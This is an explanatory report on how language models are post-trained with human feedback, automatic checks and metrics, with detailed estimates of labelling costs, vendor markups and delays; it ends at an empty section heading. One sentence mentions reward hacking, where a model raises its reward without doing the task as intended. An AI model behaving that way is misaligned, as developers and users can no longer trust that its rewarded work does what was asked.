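# Human feedback, external tools and task metrics for training language models: costs and limits

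## What feedback does in training and how much of it is needed

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a phase called pre-training. The pre-trained model can continue almost any passage fluently, but this is a different task from answering a question correctly or following an instruction. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, in which they adjust the model using examples of good answers and judgements of the answers it produces.

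Feedback consists of judgements of a model's output. Some come from people, who can judge nearly any kind of text but are slow and expensive. Others come from programs, such as a unit test that runs a piece of code or a formula that measures how far a translation overlaps with a reference translation. Programs are quick, but they exist only for some tasks. Anyone who trains a model has to choose between these sources or mix them, and the choice depends largely on how many judgements a single training run uses, which is easy to underestimate.

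### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

In the simplest kind of post-training, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The method is the same as in pre-training, but the dataset is small and carefully chosen. Nobody has to judge the model's own output. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning and call the written answers demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began this way when they built InstructGPT, an early set of instruction-following models from OpenAI. Their demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts, most of them written by a team of about 40 contractors.

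Demonstrations are of limited use in training for several reasons. Good ones take a long time to write, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy. Judging which of two answers is better is often much easier than writing the ideal one. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that a model which only imitates people cannot do better than their examples. The longer version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that written solutions often leave out the steps where a solver doubles back and checks the work, which may be what a model most needs to learn.

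### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning does away with the model answer and keeps only the judgement. The procedure is a loop:

1. The developer draws a batch of prompts.
2. The model produces one or more attempts at each prompt.
3. A person or program gives each attempt a number, the reward.
4. An algorithm changes the model's weights so that attempts with a high reward become more probable and attempts with a low reward less so.

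Then the loop starts again with the new weights. The next attempts come from a slightly different model, so nobody can collect all the judgements in advance.

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that Guo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone with no demonstrations first, shows how a reward turns into a change of weights. Its name is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model makes 16 attempts. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

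advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the advantage works out to about +1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. The update pushes the model towards the four right attempts and, less strongly, away from each of the twelve wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the rewards for that question don't push the model in either direction. Because the method judges each attempt relative to the others in its group, it needs a reward for every attempt, even clearly bad ones. To keep the model from changing too much, the algorithm limits how much any one update can gain from a change in an attempt's probability, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts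 from a reference copy of itself.

### Two routes to a reward

The loop is indifferent to where the number in step 3 comes from. In practice developers get it by one of two main routes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with people comparing outputs. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between 4 and 9 outputs for the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of 4 outputs contains 6 comparisons, where a comparison is a label that says which of two outputs is better, and a ranking of 9 contains 36. The team then trained a reward model on these comparisons. This was a second language model, with its final layer replaced by one that gives a single number r for a prompt and an output. The training rests on an old statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends only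 on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 works out to about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero. The InstructGPT team set one by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

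The last stage needed no further human labels. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. As in GRPO, a penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because a reward model only approximates its labelers' judgments and training can exploit its errors.

The other route, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), skips the comparisons. An automatic check, run by a program or external tool, supplies the reward. For mathematics problems in DeepSeek's training, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a program compared it with a reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the system ran the code against test cases. Attempts that set out their reasoning and answer in the required layout earned a second reward of equal weight, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. With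 only these two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Automatic scoring is simple, but it limits which tasks can be used for training. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions in the company's reinforcement-learning data, but no proofs, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. The science questions are all multiple-choice. When Ouyang and colleagues examined OpenAI customers' prompts in 2022, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, while classification and question answering, which suit automatic scoring, made up only about 18%.

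Metrics are used at the same point in the training loop as automatic checks. A metric is a formula that scores a text, usually by its similarity to a reference text, and its score can serve as the reward. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) lists early systems that do this, including BERTTune, which used a metric to train a translation model, and Quark, which used scores for toxicity, repetition and sentiment.

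Model judges, a middle option between people and programs, are language models that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs. DeepSeek used a model judge instead of human labelers to produce the 66,000 comparisons that trained the helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero.

### How many judgements a run consumes

Guo and colleagues report the settings for R1-Zero in enough detail to count its rewards. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps:

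32 × 16 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 scored attempts (arithmetic)

That was one run on one model in early 2025. It took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, and *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per processor. This works out to seven or eight attempts a second, at a little under 4 cents each, which covers generating the attempt, scoring it and updating the weights.

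Now put people in step 3. Suppose a marker needs one minute per attempt, which is generous, since R1-Zero's attempts could run to 32,768 tokens and in the later part of the run to twice that. The marking would take about 89,000 hours, or some 44 working years of 2,000 hours each. To keep up with the hardware, nearly 450 people would have to mark round the clock for the whole 198 hours. And for their work to cost no more than the computing, they would have to accept less than $2.30 an hour. (All of this is arithmetic on an assumed minute.)

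InstructGPT's reward model needed far less human work. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on rankings for 33,207 prompts, so R1-Zero used about 160 scored attempts for every prompt ranked for InstructGPT. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each ranking covered 4 to 9 outputs, which means the contractors looked at between about 133,000 and 299,000 outputs in all. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage was also small by later standards, at 256,000 attempts. That number falls within the range of outputs the contractors reviewed, so they could perhaps have scored one whole run by hand if the attempts had already existed.

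The team trained models of three sizes, each for 256,000 attempts, and used the same reward model to score all 768,000, not counting attempts from variants of the method. Without the reward model, people would have had to mark the attempts by hand, and do so again for each new run. The reward model also helped the team choose between versions of the fine-tuned models. A person's mark applies only to the attempt it was given to, whereas the reward model, trained on 33,207 rankings, could score text that no contractor had seen.

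So people cannot mark every attempt in a run of this size, and human judgement has to go into something reusable, such as a reward model. With an answer key, somebody settles the right answer to a question once, and a program applies it to all 16 attempts and to any later ones. Tests for code work in much the same way, and building them can draw on judgements that already exist. When DeepSeek needed tests for 7,655 programming-contest problems, it had a language model write programs that generate candidate tests, threw out the tests that correct submissions failed, and kept those that exposed incorrect submissions. A rubric is a list of criteria that someone writes for one prompt, and a model judge can then use it to mark any number of attempts.

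In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, Wu (2025) notes that a reward model can be reused across tasks but needs costly preference data, while rules are simpler and usually more stable but tend to fit only one task. How long a reward stays useful also matters. In the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, where the model raises its reward without doing the task as intended.

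### Set-up cost, marginal cost, delay and error

Four quantities are enough to compare one source of feedback with another.

The developer pays the set-up cost, F, once, before the source can score any attempt. It includes writing instructions for labelers, collecting comparisons and training a reward model on them, or building a set of tests. The marginal cost, m, is the cost of scoring each further attempt, such as a labeler's time, a pass through the reward model, or a few seconds of processor time to run tests.

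Delay is the time between an attempt and its reward. Pan and colleagues count delay and cost as the two main drawbacks of human feedback, since people cannot respond instantly. R1-Zero generated its attempts in batches of 8,192, each enough for 16 training steps, so by our calculation it needed a new batch scored about every 18 minutes. Programs that score attempts can also be too slow. DeepSeek ran its checks in parallel with other work to reduce the delay, but Guo and colleagues still made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long.

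Error is how often the reward disagrees with what the task was meant to require. An automatic check can err by accepting a wrong attempt (a false pass) or rejecting a right one (a false fail). For a reward model, the usual measure is how often it picks the output that a person preferred. InstructGPT's reward model did so 72.4% of the time for labelers whose comparisons it was trained on, and 69.6% of the time for other labelers.

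Only the first two quantities enter the bill. For n scored attempts:

total cost = F + n × m

A source of feedback with a high set-up cost and a low cost per attempt becomes cheaper than one with the opposite profile once there are enough attempts. The break-even point is the difference between the set-up costs divided by the difference between the costs per attempt. In an invented example, having people mark every attempt costs $1,000 to set up and $0.50 per attempt, while a reward model costs $25,000 to set up, nearly all of it for human comparisons, and $0.02 per attempt. The break-even point is $24,000 ÷ $0.48 = 50,000 attempts, where either source costs $26,000. For a trial of 5,000 attempts, the people would cost $3,500 and the reward model $25,100. For a run as long as R1-Zero's, the people would cost about $2.66 million and the reward model about $131,000.

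In this example, human labour has moved from m to F, and the saving depends on paying F only once, which is not guaranteed. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best model and training a new reward model from them. A developer can repeat this cycle whenever the old reward model stops being a good guide. If the $25,000 above covered only 20,000 useful training attempts before it had to be spent again, the set-up alone would cost $1.25 an attempt, and the reward model would never break even against people at 50 cents. Before relying on a break-even point, a developer therefore needs to estimate how many attempts the reward model can score before it needs renewing.

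## What human labels cost

Most of what a human label costs is somebody's time. A developer can therefore estimate the price before asking anyone for a quote. It needs to know how long a judgement takes, what the people who make it (raters) earn per hour, how many raters judge each item, and what share of the items will survive checking. Many developers buy labels through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters, and the vendor adds a markup:

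price per usable label = (minutes ÷ 60) × hourly pay × raters per item × vendor markup ÷ share kept

The markup is the client's payment divided by the raters' pay, so at a markup of 1.5 the client pays $1.50 for every dollar the raters earn. The formula leaves out set-up costs, such as writing instructions and training the raters.

### How long a judgement takes

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, timed the same group of people on three kinds of feedback. Each rater read a Reddit post, picked the better of two model-written summaries, commented on the most important flaw in a third summary, and then wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, the comment 182.5 seconds and the ideal summary 195.5 seconds. If raters are paid by the hour, one comment costs about as much as three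 comparisons.

The team hired the 31 raters, who had passed a screening, through Surge AI, a labelling vendor. The timings come from a development set of 200 posts and exclude any below 20 seconds or above 420. This removes careless clicks and breaks, but probably also some slow, honest work, and more of it from the writing tasks than from the comparisons. A client who pays by the hour may well pay for that slow work too.

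In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected two kinds of feedback on longer answers to factual questions. In one task, a rater marked every irrelevant, false or missing piece of information in a single answer and then corrected it. In the other, a rater compared four answers to the same question in all six possible pairs. Each task took about 6 minutes per question, and the team paid $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour. At that rate, feedback of the first kind on all 3,353 questions for the reward models would have cost about $5,500 in pay.

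The comparison task covers six pairs, so each comparison takes one minute and costs 27.5 cents. Comparing a pair of Reddit summaries takes about as long, although the raters in this task had to check the answers against source passages. They read the passages only once for all six comparisons. The saving is partly offset because the comparisons are not independent, since a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C.

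Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built MINT, a test of how well models solve problems over several turns using tools and written advice. They estimated that a person needs 96 seconds to write advice on one turn, or $90 for 100 turns. They calculated the $90 from US wages, and it works out to about $34 an hour, so it isn't a market price. The team had GPT-4 write the advice instead, which brought the cost of evaluating one model on 586 problems to about $100, roughly 7% of their estimate for human annotators.

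The three studies paid or assumed different wages. At a common $20 an hour, with one rater and no markup, their timings give these costs (arithmetic):

| Work | Time | Wages at $20 an hour | Source of the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of six comparisons among four answers | about 60 s | $0.33 | Wu and colleagues |
| Comparing two short summaries | 61.5 s | $0.34 | Scheurer and colleagues |
| Written advice on one turn | 96 s | $0.53 | Wang and colleagues |
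| Written comment on a short summary | 182.5 s | $1.01 | Scheurer and colleagues |
| Writing an ideal short summary | 195.5 s | $1.09 | Scheurer and colleagues |
| Marking and correcting errors in one answer | about 6 min | $2.00 | Wu and colleagues |
| Writing an answer to a factual question | about 15 min | $5.00 | earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite |

### From a minute's wages to a market price

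At 34 cents each, 100,000 comparisons of short summaries would cost about $34,000 and take some 1,700 hours. Nathan Lambert's book on RLHF gives higher market prices for 2026, at about $1 or more for a single piece of human preference data and sometimes above $10 per prompt. The units differ, since raters may compare several outputs for one prompt, and Lambert doesn't break the prices down. But the formula can account for most of the gap.

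Having several people judge each item makes the largest difference for short comparisons. When several of Scheurer and colleagues' raters judged the same ten posts, pairs of raters agreed 70% of the time on average, which is one reason to pay more than one person per item. With three raters, each comparison costs $1.03 in wages, and 100,000 comparisons cost about $102,500, which reaches the bottom of Lambert's range.

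Projects then discard some of the finished work. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge recordings of AI agents operating computers, and discarded 109 of 1,128 recordings because of quality problems. A loss of that size would raise the cost of a three-rater comparison from $1.03 to $1.13. Losses can be much higher for written material. The same team kept about 800 of about 1,500 candidate task instructions, so each usable instruction took nearly two drafts.

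Companies also have to check that raters do the work themselves. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies professionals to AI laboratories, requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly because it had caught some of them using AI to critique AI. When a vendor rejects work, the worker may bear the loss. One worker claimed that a company had closed their account over cheating allegations, which the worker denied, and left $3,000 of work unpaid.

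That complaint appears in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS that also contains enough about Mercor's finances for a rough estimate of the vendor's markup. According to its website, Mercor pays contractors over $4 million a day. Its annualized gross revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. Payouts on all 365 days would total $1.46 billion, or 73% of revenue, which is a markup of about 1.37. If Mercor pays that sum only on 260 working days, the markup is 1.9. The payout and revenue figures may also come from different months, so 1.37 is a provisional assumption that a real quote should replace.

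In return, the vendor recruits and supervises the workers and controls quality. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One founder told them that the vendors' main advantage was that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a client could hire. Interviewees found experts fairly easy to recruit but much harder to manage and check. Some laboratories have moved the work in-house, partly to avoid the vendor's margin.

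With the markup of 1.37, the short comparison costs $1.55, about four and a half times the wages of the single rater at the start. Longer judging times can explain the rest of Lambert's range. If the judgement takes six minutes instead of one, with the same $20 pay, three raters, discards and markup, the price is $9.10. A long conversation or technical answer could easily take that long to judge properly.

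Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on collecting their data and on human evaluations of the results. The three tasks together took 439.5 seconds per post, which works out to about 610 hours for the 5,000 training posts, or $12,200 at $20 an hour. A budget based only on one rater's time would therefore have fallen far short. The other $27,800 had to cover the smaller datasets, the evaluations, the screening of raters, Surge AI's share and any pay above $20 an hour, but nobody outside the project can tell how much went to each.

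### What expertise adds

Twenty dollars an hour is a reasonable figure for general work. Dagens PS gives $12 to $25 for simple tasks and an average of $31 for all AI trainers, which Mercor compiled from job sites. Mercor paid thousands of people $21 an hour on one project until November 2025, when it ended the project and offered them similar work at $16 (Ngo, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, 2025).

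Professionals earn several times as much. Mercor gives its average as $111 an hour, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has put it at around $125. The company's advertisements offer doctors $110 to $250, finance specialists $60 to $180 and lawyers $60 to $150. Mint found rates of up to $150 an hour for poets. Rarer specialisms pay more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys in October 2026. The highest figure is in the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), but it is a poor starting point for a budget.

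Almost all of these are advertised rates, and they vary widely between companies. The job board AITraining.jobs compiles *The AI Training Rate Card* from vendors' public listings, comparing median rates for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, Surge AI had the highest rate for law, medicine and finance, at $300 an hour, and Volga Partners had the lowest, at $24. In a typical kind of work, the top platform's rate was 4.35 times the bottom platform's. Raters may also receive less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that offered Swedish-speaking raters €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earnings as low as €3.

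Foody claims that laboratories want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He has an obvious interest in that being true, but rates of $250 and $400 suggest that some specialists are scarce.

Applying these rates to the timings above gives the wages for one rater, before repeated judging, discards or markup (arithmetic):

| Hourly pay | 61.5-second comparison | 6-minute judgement | 15-minute written answer |
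|---|---|---|---|
| $16, the lower Mercor offer | $0.27 | $1.60 | $4.00 |
| $31, average AI trainer | $0.53 | $3.10 | $7.75 |
| $111, average at Mercor | $1.90 | $11.10 | $27.75 |
| $250, top rate for doctors | $4.27 | $25.00 | $62.50 |
| $400, civil rights attorney | $6.83 | $40.00 | $100.00 |

The left-hand column is slightly artificial, because developers don't hire experts for simple tasks such as comparing summaries of Reddit posts. They use experts for material that other people can't judge, which usually takes longer to read, so hourly pay and time per judgement tend to rise together. An average Mercor expert earns 21 times as much for a six-minute judgement as an average trainer earns for a one-minute comparison, although the expert's hourly rate is only 3.6 times as high.

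According to Dagens PS, many experts also write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer. The right-hand column is the better guide for this work, and 15 minutes may be too low. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, said he had designed problems that he was sure no model would solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answered them in half an hour. If a client pays only for problems that the current model gets wrong, failed attempts to write them raise the price of each one that succeeds.

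### What longer work adds

The timing studies used short texts, but an agent that operates a computer may take dozens of actions, and someone has to follow them all to know whether it succeeded. Sun and colleagues documented this labour in unusual detail for OSReward, a benchmark for testing model judges.

Their raters were six computer-science graduate students who had first tried out the software. Recorded attempts ran up to 100 steps. For each one, a rater went through every screenshot, action and written thought, then marked the attempt a success or a failure and wrote down the reasons. Raters also tagged the errors in failed attempts and scored successful ones for efficiency and for how closely the agent kept to the user's intent. Three people judged each of the 1,128 attempts independently. They were unanimous on three quarters of them, and two senior reviewers examined the other 282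 together. After some were discarded, 1,019 attempts remained. The team then re-examined 373 candidates for a harder subset and found 18 wrong labels.

All of this took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes of human time per final verdict. A single reading would have averaged at most about 14 minutes even if all 800 hours had gone into the first round, so the total was high largely because each item was judged three times. At $20 an hour, a verdict would cost about $16, and at Mercor's average of $111 an hour, about $87. Both figures rest on assumed wages and exclude any vendor's markup. The 800 hours don't include writing and screening the task instructions.

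This expense may be worthwhile for a benchmark that people will use many times, but it is much harder to justify for training data. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on a separate set of nearly 100,000 judgements, which they labelled without new human annotation. At 47 minutes each, 100,000 human verdicts would take about 78,500 hours, or 39 working years, and cost $1.6 million at $20 an hour. Using one rater per attempt would cut the time and cost to under a third, but the raters in the more careful procedure disagreed on a quarter of the attempts.

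There is little data for pricing human labels on work that takes a skilled person a full day or more. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that it was short of measured human times for tasks of eight hours or longer. Judging a task may take much less time than doing it, but a developer who wants experts to mark day-long projects will probably have to run a timed pilot first.

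### Labels against computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for training. They added up the estimated revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, and divided the total by the reported computing costs of six models from that year, among them GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

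The numerator of that ratio covers much more than the denominator. A labelling company's revenue comes from all of its customers, including those who had nothing to do with the six models, while the computing costs are only the marginal costs of the final training runs. The $202,000 for R1-Zero is also a marginal cost of this kind. Zhu and Kang state that they left out the construction of data centres and the research before each run. Vendors' revenue, however, misses labelling by laboratories' own staff, which would raise the ratio. On balance, 3.1 is probably too high for those six models, though labelling could still have cost more than computing.

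Zhu and Kang's growth figure is weaker. They estimate that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3, and they attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor's annual revenue rising from $1 million to $100 million. But they also cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI took in about $870 million in 2024, and an extra $99 million at Mercor could not have multiplied a total of that size by 88. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which Zhu and Kang don't expect to last.

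Barber and Denain seem to contradict the whole claim when they write that compute spending "will still dwarf" spending on reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workspaces with tasks and graders in which a model practises. They cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. $1 billion would be about 5% of that. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, but they don't think this changes the conclusion.

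Both claims can be true, because they divide by different things. OpenAI's $19 billion pays for research computing in general, of which a final training run is one part. Suppose final runs took a tenth of a laboratory's research computing. Labelling at 3.1 times the cost of the final runs would then equal 31% of the research total, and it would exceed that total only if final runs took up more than about a third of it. The numerators differ as well. Spending on environments excludes ordinary comparisons and demonstrations, and it includes a good deal of software engineering. (What a task with an automatic check costs is a separate matter, and prices there run much higher than for a comparison.)

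More recent figures show much higher spending on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The $1 billion for environments would be about 2.5% of that annual rate. Anthropic's total is even broader than OpenAI's, since it isn't limited to research.

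Laboratories' current spending on human labels has to be estimated from their suppliers' figures. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, confirms the $4 million a day at Mercor and divides it among 30,000 contractors. That is $133 each, or little more than an hour's work at the company's average rate, so most of them presumably work part-time. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* repeats an earlier Bloomberg figure of over $2 million a day. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, puts Mercor's annual recurring revenue at $75 million in February 2025 and $450 million that October. Since $2 million a day is $730 million a year, more than the October revenue, the reports may differ in date or in what they count as revenue, but spending has clearly grown fast. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic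 and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS. Adding Mercor's $2 billion gives about $3 billion from all their customers, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spends on computing at its latest annual rate.

For a small developer, human labels can cost far more than computing. Zhu and Kang looked at two models whose makers published their training costs. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training samples. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 samples. At an assumed $100 per human label, labeling the samples would cost 28 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

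The result of that calculation depends mostly on the $100 price per label. That would pay for 54 minutes of an average Mercor expert's time, which is believable for a hard problem with a checked solution but far too much for a comparison of two summaries. MiniMax didn't disclose what it paid for data, and Zhu and Kang's figure applies only if people, rather than another model, did the labelling. A fairer comparison divides the computing cost in each example by the number of samples, which gives the label price at which labelling and computing cost the same. For MiniMax-M1 that price is $3.57. Three-rater comparisons at $1.55 each would cost less than half as much as the computing, but six-minute judgements from a $111-an-hour expert would cost more than three times as much. For SkyRL-SQL the price is 60 cents, which at $20 an hour buys less than two minutes of one person's time.

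## How long human labels take to arrive

A rater needs about a minute to compare two short summaries, but a developer who orders 100,000 such comparisons may wait weeks for them. The developer spends much of that time finding raters, explaining the task and checking their first results. The labels can also become less useful during the wait, because the model keeps changing.

### Buying comparisons from a vendor

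Companies publish little about how they buy human data, but Lambert describes the process from the buyer's side in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF.

A developer first has to find a vendor with available raters. Vendors can organise only a limited number of people and tend to favour customers with large budgets or influential brands, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Default contracts often forbid the buyer from openly releasing what it makes with the data. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

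Next, the developer and vendor agree on instructions for the raters, usually a long document that sets priorities and covers borderline cases. OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT are a well-known example. The developer and vendor also have to schedule the work, weeks in advance for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and programming. If the developer later wants to collect the labels on a stronger model instead, the vendor may be unable to reschedule.

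The data then arrives in weekly batches. In Lambert's example, a fairly small contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks. In the first weeks, the two sides refine the task, and the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the data. By week 4 or 5, the data should be visibly improving the model.

That leaves little time to react. If the developer spreads its payments evenly, it has spent about $333,000 by the end of week 4. At the earlier estimate of $1.55 for a three-rater comparison, this works out to about 54,000 comparisons a week, enough to keep about 70 raters busy full time. A vendor can't easily leave that many people idle while the developer repairs its training code.

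First-time buyers often get into trouble because they need working reward-model training, reinforcement learning and evaluations before the first batch arrives. Otherwise, they can't tell the vendor in time what to change. Lambert describes teams that see no clear gain on their evaluations but have to spend the last weeks of the contract collecting comparisons from models they have little confidence in. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data across the industry probably never reaches a final model.

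Written demonstrations are easier to schedule. A developer trains on the text itself, so it matters much less which model version was current when someone wrote it.

### Why late labels lose value

Suppose an early model often ignores half of the question. Raters will prefer complete answers, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score those answers higher. After some training, nearly every answer is complete, and the reward model has to rank answers that differ in accuracy or tone. The old comparisons are still correct, but they contain little information about those differences.

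Developers therefore try to collect on-policy data, meaning labels on outputs of the model being trained or a very recent version of it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers repeatedly gave crowdworkers new models, collected comparisons and trained again. They typically did this every week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained only on the original, static dataset. The later rounds supplied many more high-quality answers, which should help a reward model learn finer distinctions. However, reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied, so raters see a narrower range as the rounds continue.

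Meta did the same on a larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open models. Its raters delivered more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert counts 14 stages, which would work out to about 100,000 comparisons a week. Meta used the comparisons to train five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round of tuning, the team gathered comparisons on the latest models' outputs, because a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on outputs unlike those it learned from. Raters also compared the new version's outputs with the previous version's, so each batch doubled as a test of whether the model had improved.

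Older data was still useful. Meta kept publicly available comparisons in its training data and saw no harm from them. When Meta trained the third version of the model only on outputs sampled from the second, the model became worse at composing rhyming lines. Adding back the best outputs of all earlier versions largely fixed this.

Two more recent experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. In *CroCo* (2026), training EuroLLM-9B on pairs made from its own outputs improved it in 10 of 14 settings. When the pairs came from another model, aya-3B, and everything else stayed the same, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the outputs, not their quality, but aya-3B is also the smaller model, so weaker answers may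 explain part of it.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that whether a model learns more from its own outputs or from outside data depends on the stage of training. The researchers trained three models for two rounds each, trying every order of the two sources. Outside data could work better early in training, but after a first round on it, a model gained more from its own outputs. A developer with a limited budget could therefore start with existing comparisons and save its money for fresh labels later.

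A reward model can also be a poor match for the model it scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes 17 reinforcement learning runs on the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each run used a different reward model. Before training, Tulu's average score on nine tasks was 54.1.

| Reward models used | Tulu's score after training |
|---|---|
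| Nine good ones, built on Tulu and trained on matching prompts | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu but trained on other prompts | 57.0 and 58.5 |
| Three built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The other three were deliberately poor reward models.) The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and were the best at choosing among 16 outputs from a model that wasn't being trained. Their weakness appeared only when their scores were used to train a model, so a developer who tests a reward model on a fixed set of outputs could easily miss it.

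Lambert cites this work as evidence for on-policy data, but it only partly supports that claim. Two of the Llama-based reward models were trained on the same mix of comparisons as one of the good ones, so their problem came from the model they were built on. The two trained on other prompts are better evidence, because their data came from a separate collection, while the data with matching prompts included some of Tulu's own outputs. None of the runs varied the age of the labels. *RewardBench 2* advises copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of using somebody else's finished one, and this still holds for anyone planning a new round.

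### Waiting within a round and between rounds

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps took 198 hours. If each step had waited for a weekly batch of human labels, the run would have taken 200 years. DeepSeek generated the attempts for 16 steps at a time, and labelling them in those batches would cut the wait to 650 weeks, or 12.5 years.

A reward model removes this wait within a round. For *Llama 2*, Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, each on a batch of 512, and an iteration on the largest model took about 330 seconds. At that rate, a full run took about 18 to 37 hours, and nobody had to label anything during it.

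Between rounds, the developer has to wait for people again:

total time = steps × time per step + rounds × wait for labels

Suppose a developer divides a run as long as R1-Zero's into 14 rounds and waits a week for new comparisons before each. The computing still takes a little over 8 days, but waiting for the labels adds 98 days, bringing the total to about 106. Getting each batch of labels one day sooner would save 14 days, compared with about 4 days from doubling the speed of the hardware.

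The developer could keep training while raters work, but then the labels would be out of date when they arrived. It could also plan fewer rounds, at the risk of using each reward model for too long. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that their team at Meta went through 15 versions of its chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and September 2025. That works out to about one version every six weeks, even though the later versions had millions of real conversations to draw on.

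### When raters need training first

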